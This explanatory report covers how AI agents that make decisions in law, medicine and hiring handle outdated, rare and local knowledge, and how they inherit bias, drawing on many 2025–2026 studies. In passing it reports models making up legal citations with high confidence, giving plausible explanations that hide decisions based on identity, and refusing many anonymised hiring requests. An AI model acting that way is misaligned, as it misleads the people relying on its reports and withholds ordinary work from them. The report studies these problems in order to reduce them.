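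In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) measured how a model's training cutoff affects legal decisions. They had a language model write questions about German law, and legal experts kept 115 on provisions that had changed after November 2024. The two models tested, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, had training data that ended before those changes. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be in writing with a signature, but since January 2025 an email has been enough.

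The researchers compared the models' unaided answers with answers based on web search and on retrieval from a collection of six German statutes. For retrieval, software first read the date of the events from the question and excluded every version of the law that was not in force that day. The model then named the relevant statute. Finally, the system selected passages, either by their similarity to the question or by having the model choose from the table of contents, and gave them to the model with the question.

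Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on the outcome, the reasoning, the choice of provision and the choice of version. Retrieval averaged between 0.78 and 0.88 on these criteria, and web search between 0.25 and 0.67. The unaided models did worst on reasoning and on the version of the law, where Claude scored between 0.08 and 0.11 and ChatGPT between 0.18 and 0.21. The table shows how many answers earned full marks for the outcome and for the reasoning.

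| Source of the law | ChatGPT-5.1, outcome | ChatGPT-5.1, reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | 40% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Web search | 47% | 3% | 63% | 17% |
| Retrieval by similarity | 83% | 50% | 87% | 51% |
| Retrieval by table of contents | 83% | 46% | 83% | 50% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so random guessing would get about half of them right. The unaided models did worse than that, probably because the researchers had chosen questions to which the old law gives the wrong answer, so a model that keeps applying the old law will keep getting them wrong. The researchers told the models to decline when they lacked information. Claude declined 22 times, and ChatGPT never did.

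The study's conditions favoured retrieval. The questions came from the same statutes as the collection, so the collection always contained the right text, and each question stated the date that mattered. A real benefits claim may contain several dates, such as those of the application, the income and the decision, and the builder has to determine which one governs. Even in the study, about half of the answers based on retrieval did not get full marks for reasoning, so a model that finds the right text may still misapply it.

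The date filter matters more than the method of finding passages. The two methods did about equally well, but accuracy fell substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the filter in a smaller test. An agent also needs earlier versions of the law to decide old cases. One of their further questions concerns an auditor's mistake in March 2020, when the law limited liability to €1 million. The limit is now €1.5 million, so an agent that always used the current version would award too much to a client who lost €1.2 million. On questions about a single provision that had since changed, retrieval with newer models scored 0.48 to 0.83 for the outcome, compared with 0.42 to 0.67 for web search.

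Web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points lower on older events than on recent ones, and Prior and colleagues suspect that search tools favour fresh pages. A builder whose agent handles appeals against decisions from several years ago therefore needs a collection that keeps superseded rules, with the dates each was in force. Replacing old documents with new ones would lead the agent to apply current rules to old decisions.

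### Deciding when to look something up

Retrieval helps only when a model searches, and in the web-search test, ChatGPT and Claude chose whether to do so. A model that treats an outdated rule as current may not check it. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) provides 400 questions for testing whether commercial models search, answer or abstain at the right times. Some of the questions are based on news from after the models' cutoffs.

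Having an agent search whenever its model is unsure of an answer works poorly for outdated facts. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six small open models who held certain posts or owned certain companies, and checked whether the answer had changed since each model's cutoff. The models were as confident about a former office-holder as about a current one, and methods based on uncertainty or on signs of a wrong answer scored between 0.49 and 0.56 at separating changed facts from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

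A simple classifier trained on the models' internal values scored between 0.80 and 0.93. The models cannot have learned about events after their training, so the classifier may be detecting signs that a fact was likely to change, such as a coach's long time in the job. In a simulation where an agent could check only 20% of its facts, the classifier found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 45% for a measure of uncertainty. Builders who use a closed model cannot use this method because they lack access to the model's internal values. It is safer for them to list the facts that can change, such as income limits and interest rates, and have ordinary software retrieve these for every case.

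### Facts that change after the decision

Even an agent with current information can make a decision that is out of date by the time someone carries it out. A lender may approve a loan on Monday and pay it out ten days later, after the rules have changed. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, calculate the chance that a fact is still true when it matters. If it changes at a constant average rate λ, then

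P(still true) = e^(−λ × age of the information at the decision) × e^(−λ × time from decision to action)

If an interest-rate sheet changes once every 50 days on average, λ is 0.02 per day. If the agent looks up the sheet at approval, the chance that the sheet is still current ten days later is e^(−0.2), or 82%. If the agent's copy is already five days old at approval, the chance is e^(−0.3), or 74%. Better retrieval can therefore raise the chance from 74% to at most 82%. The formula suits prices better than laws, because laws often change on dates announced in advance, which an agent can check.

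To deal with the remaining risk, Merimi and colleagues propose a decision ledger. For each decision, the agent records the choice, the evidence, the date of the action and the last moment the decision can change. It also writes a few watch conditions, which describe events that would undermine the choice. Software compares incoming news with these conditions and returns a decision to the model only if an item matches.

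One test used 128 invented decisions, such as the choice of a restaurant that later loses its electricity. Half of the decisions needed to change. With no news after the decision, every model was right 50% of the time. When the software forwarded only news that mentioned the chosen option by name, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 62.5% of the time. With watch conditions it reached 91.4%, because these also caught indirect causes, such as repairs at the substation that supplies the restaurant's district.

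Weaker models gained less because they changed decisions that were still sound. Ministral 8B reached only 61.7% with watch conditions. Given exactly the news related to each decision, it kept 19% of the decisions that should have stood, whereas Claude kept all of them. Ministral often reacted to a disruption that would end before the activity began or start after it was over. In lending, the equivalent mistake would be withdrawing an approval because of a rule that takes effect only after the payment.

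The decisions and the news in these tests are artificial, and nobody has yet shown that a ledger works as well for loans or hospital referrals. But part of the idea does not depend on the model's judgment. If a lender records which version of each rule an approval relied on, ordinary software can find every outstanding loan that a new rule affects and send it back for review.

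## Gaps in subject, language and place

A model can also lack a fact that has not changed for decades, because the fact rarely appeared in its training data. An agent built on that model may then misjudge a degree from a small foreign university, a symptom of a rare disease or a provincial licensing rule.

### Why models learn rare facts badly

Pretraining lowers the model's total loss over the corpus, so a fact affects training in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose a model gives the right completion of a fact a probability of 10% but could learn to give it 90%. Each appearance of the fact then adds log₂(0.9/0.1), or about 3.2 bits, of avoidable loss. The total is about 32,000 bits for a fact in 10,000 documents but only 32 bits for a fact in ten, so training does little to adjust the weights for the rarer fact.

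According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), later training on common text can overwrite the little that a model has learned about rare subjects. A model may also lower its training loss more easily by learning a generic guess than by learning the specific truth. For example, it might learn to call anyone born in eighteenth-century France a peasant. A model may also fail to output a fact it has stored, because the software that picks each token often discards improbable ones. Mistakes about rare subjects therefore tend to sound plausible.

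*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) took thousands of quiz questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions with around ten such documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. People given the background text did best on the questions with few documents, so those questions were not simply harder. The team then deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a smaller model on the remaining documents. It did much worse than a model trained on the full corpus, but only on questions that originally had many documents, so the documents themselves probably produced the knowledge.

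Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, found the same pattern in nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining corpus, FineWeb-Edu, is searchable. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five. The smallest nanochat models, with 561 million parameters, answered almost no questions correctly, however often the answers appeared. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, frequency still affected accuracy, but less.

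### Which subjects models know worst

Frontier models know far more than these, but their knowledge is still uneven. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts. Six were proprietary, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other 26 were open-weight, from Gemma 4 E2B to Kimi K3. The questions came from web pages that a quality filter had rejected, and they covered facts on which sources disagree. Mother Teresa's date of birth, for instance, appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910.

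For "complete recall", a model had to give every verified version of the fact and nothing incorrect, without documents or tools. Giving only some versions counted as partial recall. The table shows the average rate of complete recall across all 32 models.

| Field | Complete recall |
|---|---|
| People, organisations and events | 38.7% |
| Digital content and entertainment | 32.1% |
| News events and public information | 22.7% |
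| Government and civic affairs | 12.0% |
| Consumer products and services | 6.2% |

These figures understate what the models know. In government and civic affairs, the models gave at least one verified version, with no errors, in another 55.6% of answers. The averages also include very small models. Kimi K3, the best of the 32, had complete recall on 52.4% of all questions and failed outright on 2.4%.

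The ranking of fields is more useful to someone building an agent than the percentages. Pan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia, which developers often repeat in their training data, covers prominent people and events more than product prices and vote counts. An agent that checks eligibility or values a borrower's equipment works mostly with the second kind of fact. Partial recall is also risky because a model that can recall only one of two conflicting figures has no basis for flagging the conflict.

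### Telling weak language skill from missing local knowledge

If a model gives a wrong answer in Swahili about Kenyan land law, it may have misinterpreted the Swahili or may lack information about the law. Switching to a model with better Swahili would solve only the first problem, and giving the model a copy of the law would solve only the second.

Researchers distinguish weak language skill from missing knowledge by asking each question in both the local language and English. A model that is right only in English is probably weak in the local language, while one that is wrong in both probably lacks the fact. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) used this method with more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from exams and licence tests in 86 countries. Guessing would score 25%. The study also separated facts that are the same everywhere, such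 as physical laws, from those found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and regional historical figures.

| Model | Universal facts, original language | Universal facts, English | Local facts, original language | Local facts, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% | 60.8% |
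| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% | 72.1% | 57.0% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 53.8% | 29.5% | 35.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B scores 16 points lower on universal facts when the question is not in English. The three frontier models in the table show no such drop on average, but they are weaker on local knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored 86.1% on well-documented facts about particular places and 72.5% on facts from local sources.

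The models seem to lack some knowledge regardless of language. As a group, they did no better than guessing in either language on 13.6% of the questions about particular places. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of these failures. Faulty answer keys may account for a few of the failures, but would hardly explain why they cluster in certain countries.

The frontier models' lower scores in English could partly reflect poor translation, because GPT-5.5 translated the questions and people did not check them all. However, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, found a similar effect with translations that native speakers had checked. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages and estimated each model's ability, θ, separately for each language and type of question:

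P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − difficulty))

They then subtracted the language gap on universal questions from the gap on local ones:

knowledge gap = (θ local language − θ English, on local questions) − (θ local language − θ English, on universal questions)

For Telugu and Nepali, the average gap was −1.22 on universal questions and −0.27 on local ones. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly in English would therefore answer about 54% of universal questions and 75% of local ones correctly in Telugu or Nepali. The difference between the two gaps averaged 0.95 and was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language, which suggests that models retrieve local knowledge more easily in the local language, even when their command of that language is poor.

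An agent that translates every case into English before deciding may therefore lose access to knowledge that the model has. Knowledge learned in English can also be hard to retrieve in other languages. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model trained on certain subjects only in English could, when asked in Persian, retrieve about 40% of what it had learned about them.

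### Medicine across languages and countries

A medical agent can speak a patient's language well and still follow another country's medical practice. *HealMed* (2026) tests language ability with the same 1,000 medical questions in nine languages. Two bilingual medical experts reviewed every translation. On questions with fixed answers, five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages, which have more digital text.

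Most of the other nine models did much worse. Across all 14, average accuracy was 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. An overall score can hide these gaps. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B both averaged about 65%, but Qwen lost 26.8 points in the less-resourced languages and Gemma lost 9.7. Models with medical training lost between 13.6 and 20.8 points, so a hospital in Durban could get worse results from a medical model than from a general one. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), which covers 56 models, also reports pronounced gaps in Swahili and Zulu, and in Wolof and Yoruba.

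HealMed uses the same questions everywhere, so it cannot show whether a model's answers reflect how treatment differs between countries. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested this with BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work with separate American and international editions. They wrote 731 cases on which the editions disagree, each in an American and an international version, and gave both versions to seven Gemini models.

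The models followed the right guidance 11.1 percentage points more often in the American versions. In international cases, they sometimes used local terms, such as NHS pathways or the British emergency number 999, while applying American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. A reviewer who checked only whether the answer sounded British would miss this mistake. The study comes mainly from Google and covers seven models, all Google's. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded all the answers, including its own, although its grades matched physicians' on 89% of a sample.

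Models from different countries may have different strengths. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), GPT-5 named the relevant guideline more often than DeepSeek and Qwen models for most countries and organisations, but not for mainland China. No model named the relevant guideline more than 60% of the time for any country or organisation.

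### Law across languages and countries

Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, separated the effect of language from that of place by asking three models about the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, and its Saudi counterpart in both English and Arabic. The models correctly identified which article covered a given matter 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR, but only 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law. The language of the question made no consistent difference. The models gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for 91% of the citations they made up. This was a small test of free or open models, with only 55 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gap between the two laws is too large to be due to chance.

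*Place Matters* (2025) reports a significant association between the place a question concerns and how often even leading closed models invent legal facts.

A model may also apply another country's law even when it has learned the right one. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts that named no country, on matters such as unemployment insurance. When instructed to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed this tendency. A decision-making agent usually has to give one answer, so its builder should state the country in every request rather than leave the model to infer it from the applicant's language.

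### Searching an open corpus

If a model's corpus is public, a builder can check whether it covers the names and terms in the agent's cases. Infini-gram, a search engine for very large corpora, counts how often an exact phrase appears. OLMoTrace matches wording in the model's output to passages in the training data. A university that plans to screen foreign applicants could search the corpus for the colleges named on last year's forms and list those that rarely appear.

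Raw counts overstate coverage, because a document can contain the right words without the fact. Gu and colleagues therefore retrieved the 100 documents that best matched each question, kept those that contained the answer, and had a language model check whether the text around it answered the question. For one set of real search queries, 73.9% of the questions passed the second step and 66.2% passed the third. One document failed because it mentioned South Carolina only as a team's opponent, when the question was who had won a championship.

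An open corpus can also give a rough idea of what a closed model was trained on. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that the same facts tended to be common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. But these corpora were older and mostly in English. A developer that has since licensed medical archives or commissioned text in Yoruba may have filled gaps that the open corpora still have.

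### Testing a closed model on the agent's own cases

Scoring the model on a stratified sample is the more direct method, and the only one that measures a closed model itself. The builder divides past cases into groups by subject, language, country and rarity, then draws enough cases from each group to judge the model's performance on that group separately.

Suppose 10% of a lender's applicants work for foreign employers. A random sample of 200 files would include about 20 of them. If the agent handles 14 of those 20 correctly, its accuracy for that group is 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Sampling 100 files from each group cuts that margin to about nine points. If the agent is right on 95% of files with domestic employers and 70% of those with foreign employers, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%, which would hide the lower accuracy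 for applicants with foreign employers.

The builder should run every case twice, once with no documents and once with the document that settles it.

| Without the document | With the document | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Mostly right | No gap in this group |
| Mostly wrong | Mostly right | Missing knowledge, which retrieval could supply |
| Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | Weak language skill or reasoning, or a faulty answer key |
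| Mostly right | Mostly wrong | Irrelevant parts of the document distract the model |

For groups in the third row, carefully translating the same cases into the model's strongest language would help show whether language is the problem. A third run, in which the agent finds its own documents, tests the search. Bergamaschi and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five guidelines by title. It included the right one for 97.3% of treatment cases, where the condition was usually known, but for only 56.1% of cases that began with unexplained symptoms, which are the cases a triage agent mainly handles.

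An agent that works in several countries also needs a check that its decisions change where the law requires them to. *CrossLex* (2026) poses the same facts, such as a 16-year-old's purchase of an online membership, under Chinese, Californian and German law. A builder can do the same with its own cases.

A benchmark's answer key also has to suit the place where the model is used. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a health chatbot for Indian women that lost marks on HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark, partly because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

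### Why public benchmark scores can mislead

Published scores may not be able to replace this work, because overlap between the test and the training data can make them too high. The corpus may contain the test questions and their answers, which the model can then repeat. It may also contain the facts behind the questions. The model then has real knowledge of those facts, but its score is weak evidence of how well it will handle cases whose facts are missing from the corpus.

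The second form is easy to see in nanochat. One version with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact answer to 19.6% of the search queries whose answers were in its corpus and 0.8% of the others. Its score on the whole set would be about 13%, which matches neither group's score. Overlap helped even when the models were given a passage containing the answer and did not need to remember it. On these reading questions, the same version was right on 73.6% of those whose answers were also in its corpus and 68.8% of the rest.

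Overlap can also distort comparisons between languages. Many multilingual tests, including HealMed and the universal questions that Zhang and colleagues used, are translations of English tests that have been online for years. If a model has memorized the English version, its language gap will seem larger than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' calculation, this would also exaggerate the local language's advantage for local knowledge.

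Developers almost never report overlap between training data and tests, so a builder should give more weight to tests with new questions. About 78% of the material in INCLUDE-2.0 was previously unpublished, though future models may train on it now that it is public. The builder's own case files avoid this problem as long as they stay private.

### How far larger models and retrieval close the gaps

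Many builders expect these gaps to disappear as models grow and agents look things up. The expectation about growth has partly come true. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times BLOOM's size, to answer rare questions as well as people do. Developers have since found better ways to improve models, and the best models now rarely fail completely on obscure facts. The strongest commercial models have also closed most of their language gap in medicine.

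However, size alone has not been enough to close these gaps. Among the open models that Romanou and colleagues tested, larger ones answered more questions correctly, but there was no reliable evidence that they had a smaller gap between English and other languages. The frontier models were still an average of 14.5 points less accurate on facts from local sources than on well-documented facts about a place.

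Retrieval helps more with missing facts, provided it finds the right text. In the international medical cases, web search raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average, while supplying the correct edition of the guideline raised it by 18.9 points, to 77.0%. The correct editions also halved the gap between American and international cases, to 5.4 points. Models did worse with the wrong country's edition than with no document. Since search engines often return American pages, ordinary software should select documents by country before they reach the model.

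Even with the right guideline, almost a quarter of the international answers fell short of the standard, partly because the guideline was long. On the study's main set of American cases, every model did better with a short extract than with the full guideline, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 96.2% with the extract. Gu and colleagues likewise found that each irrelevant passage they added made nanochat less accurate.

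Official sources may also be incomplete. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), a system built to search the statutes of all 50 American states answered 83% of questions about unemployment law correctly when scored against a reference list from the US Department of Labor. When the researchers checked the apparent errors against the statutes, many were valid provisions that the department had missed, and the system's measured accuracy rose to 92%. In a country where nobody has put the current rules into a searchable collection, an agent has no reliable source to search and should refer cases that depend on local rules to a person who knows them.

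## How inherited bias behaves inside an agent, and what reduces it

Retrieval can give an agent a missing rule, but it does not change how the model treats two people with identical files. Most of the bias tests described so far used short prompts containing little besides the case. A working agent's prompt may also include the employer's name, a description of its culture, a quota and notes from earlier conversations. Any of these can change how strongly the model acts on a preference it learned in training.

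### Company details and quotas

Karvonen and Marks measured this effect in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models 111 real résumés from IT workers, varied the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each person. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Gemma 3). Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement on fair hiring. With a short prompt, the gaps in interview rates between Black and White applicants were close to zero, and below two percentage points in all the open models.

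Karvonen and Marks then added job locations and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and the three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points, even with the anti-bias instructions still in place. Across all the realistic settings, gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 points under some individual instructions. The gaps always favoured Black and female applicants. They remained about as large when the researchers deleted the careers page's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause.

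A quota had a similar effect. The gap caused by the Meta text disappeared when the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Part of the explanation may be that the short test contained few close decisions. The open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants there but only 40% to 83% in the realistic test, which put many more applicants near the cutoff, where a name can change the decision. The short test may therefore have missed a preference the models already had. A builder should test with the agent's full prompt and at the acceptance rate the agent will have in use. The null results of September 2026 came from short prompts, so they cannot replace such a test.

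Context can also disadvantage women and minorities. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, six small models were told a candidate's gender or race and rated how well a job suited that candidate. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" in the job advertisement lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered non-White candidates' scores.

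The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for any mention of race or gender and found none, even for 63 résumés where Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's identity. Its explanation for accepting Tamika Williams was that skills from government work were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, and gave as one reason that his experience was mainly in government. Either explanation would seem reasonable to a reviewer who saw only one of them.

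### Profiles, memory and everyday choices

Some agents act for one person over a long period and keep a profile of that person. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports that a demographic persona can change how well an agent performs a task, even when the persona is irrelevant to the task.

An agent's memory can also preserve its users' prejudices. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with three kinds of memory, simulating 100 exchanges with a user. Some of the user's questions came with a prejudiced anecdote, such as one blaming a particular group for a setback at work. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers asked the models for decisions, such as salary estimates, about people who differed in one trait. The differences between groups grew over time and spread to traits that the anecdotes had not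 mentioned. A standing instruction to be fair helped only slightly and briefly. Attaching a fairness tag to each exchange before storing it cut the growth by more than half. The simulated user was prejudiced by design, so the experiment shows that memory can amplify bias but doesn't measure how often it does.

Most of an agent's choices are much smaller than a hiring decision. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for bias in such choices, using daily activities from the American Time Use Survey. For each activity, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. It then chose an option while playing 20 invented people from each racial, gender or political group. The researchers kept 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly. When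 they repeated 306 of these with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups ranked in a similar order more than 92% of the time.

Some patterns recurred across unrelated situations. Native American and Pacific Islander personas used formal channels, such as an online booking form, in 39.9% of the relevant choices, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas. Over ten such choices, that would leave about four written records instead of six. Each choice does little harm, but together they would leave the person with less evidence for a later refund claim or appeal.

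These results do not show how common such bias is. Alexander and colleagues searched for disparities and let GPT-5.4 rewrite a situation up to three times if the situation produced none. They also told the model which group to play, whereas an agent in use may have to infer the user's group or may never consider it.

To find out which disparities matter most to people, the researchers showed 500 American adults pairs of cases and asked which one deserved review first. Across 8,010 choices, participants tended to pick cases with high stakes and cases in which everyone in a group had chosen alike. The size of the gap mattered only for political groups. On pairs that many participants saw, they agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance.

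Participants' own stereotypes affected some of these choices. In one case, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women seem scared, while another thought it "definitely fits". A third distrusted a case in which men called caregivers more often than women did, because the participant believed women are more attentive to children. Only 13 of the 451 written explanations openly used a stereotype to defend a disparity, so the study cannot show how widespread this is. But builders who rely on user complaints to find bias may hear least about biases that match common beliefs.

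### Anti-bias instructions and hidden names

A builder who uses a closed model can still change its input. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared two such changes in Japanese. The researchers put 12 male and 12 female names on 60 résumés and had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, score the applicants from 1 to 10. Résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average.

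Telling the models to disregard the applicant's name and gender reduced the difference by only 0.023 points, and the margin of error included zero. The researchers tried just one wording, and another might work better, but the four English instructions that Karvonen and Marks tested also failed.

Replacing the names with a placeholder removed nearly all of women's advantage. That result was almost guaranteed, because the male and female versions were identical except for the name. The study shows that names caused the gap, but not that hiding them would be enough with real applications, which can reveal gender in other ways. The standard Japanese résumé, for example, includes a photograph. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, so the researchers had to leave the model out of this comparison.

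Other details in a résumé can reveal a person's group after the name is removed. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. They then asked models to guess the applicants' gender and ethnicity. The table shows how well Gemini 3 Flash did as the résumés included more of these details. The F1 score accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, and a perfect score is 1.

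| Details on the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | about 0.97 or higher | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97 or higher | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97 or higher | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

These details also affected the decisions of the 18 models in the study. Résumés that suggested Chinese or White men generally did best, and those that suggested Malay or Indian women did worst. In head-to-head choices, the win rates of a model's best- and worst-treated groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical details, so ordinary résumés would probably produce smaller gaps. Some details could also be relevant to the job. For example, a robotics club may suggest technical skill. But when four models were tested on résumés that differed only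 in the language listed, all four chose the Chinese-associated version most often, although no vacancy required a particular language.

Education can also reveal race. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni group, the open models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those of Georgetown and Emory. An employer could hide colleges too, but would then lose information about qualifications. Graduation dates can still reveal age when names are hidden.

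Asking the model to explain its decision is no more reliable at reducing bias. In the Singapore study, the average gap was 6.5 points without an explanation and 7.2 with a short one, but the overall difference was not significant and results varied widely between models. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither asking for reasoning nor adding a statement in favour of diversity consistently reduced gender bias. Asking for reasoning also made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

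### Editing the model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. These lists can be treated as points in space, and a trait such as race or gender often corresponds to a direction in that space. Karvonen and Marks found these directions in the four open models and stopped the activations from varying along them. For race, the procedure at each layer is as follows:

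1. Run the model on invented cases with White-associated names and on matching cases with Black-associated names. Average the activations for each set to get r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract r₂ from r₁, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Calculate the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
4. While the agent is running, replace the activations v of every token with

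v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The product v·u measures how far the activations lie towards one group or the other. Suppose that a layer has only two numbers per token, that u is (0.6, 0.8), and that the two groups average 3 and 1 along u, so the midpoint b is 2. A token with activations (1, 3) has a v·u of 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, the same as the first group's average. The edit subtracts (3 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.4, 2.2), whose product with u is 2. It doesn't change the part of the activations at right angles to u. The researchers also subtracted a similar correction for a gender direction.

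The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in all settings, including those with company details and quotas, and to below one point in most. The directions came from short invented cases that signalled race through names and similar cues, but the edit also reduced the bias towards graduates of particular colleges. It therefore reduces bias from some of the clues that remain after a builder hides names.

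The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general ability, by 0.10 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma 3 12B. A simpler edit, which set the value along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

MMLU does not show whether the edited model still chooses the right applicants. In the realistic test, Gemma 3 12B accepted 53.5% of applicants before the edit and 67.0% after it. Even if two equally large groups started 12 points apart, moving both to a rate between the original two would change the overall rate by at most six points. The overall rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must have made the model more lenient in general, and an employer would have to recheck the accuracy of its decisions.

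A model can also retain information about race that has no visible effect on its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. It approved Black and White applicants at similar rates, but the difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer. The researchers then amplified this difference and added it back in the middle layers. This reversed nearly all the decisions when it pushed White applicants' activations towards those of Black applicants, but the opposite push had little effect. In Qwen2.5, another open model, the asymmetry was the opposite. They used 5 to 40 times the average difference, far more than a name would normally produce, so the result does not mean that the model discriminates in ordinary use. But they also made it discriminate consistently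 by fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 of its parameters.

Activation editing requires the model's weights and software that can change its calculations as it runs, so builders who use GPT, Claude or Gemini through the developer's service can't apply it. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders. Nobody has shown that the method works for age or disability, the traits for which models most consistently disadvantage people.

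### Human review of biased advice

Many employers rely on a person to catch an agent's mistakes. In a 2024 survey that Wilson and colleagues cite, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five male applicants. Two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four had equally good résumés and the fifth applicant was unqualified, so choosing only qualified applicants meant favouring one group two to one. A simulated AI advised the participants, and its moderate bias copied that of three real models.

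The table gives the results for well-paid jobs. The last column is the share of shortlists on which White applicants held two of the three places.

| Simulated advice | Share of recommendations for White applicants | Shortlists that favoured White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Strongly in favour of White applicants | 100% | 90% |
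| Moderately against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, people chose evenly. They reproduced moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even those who rated the advice as poor shifted towards it. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

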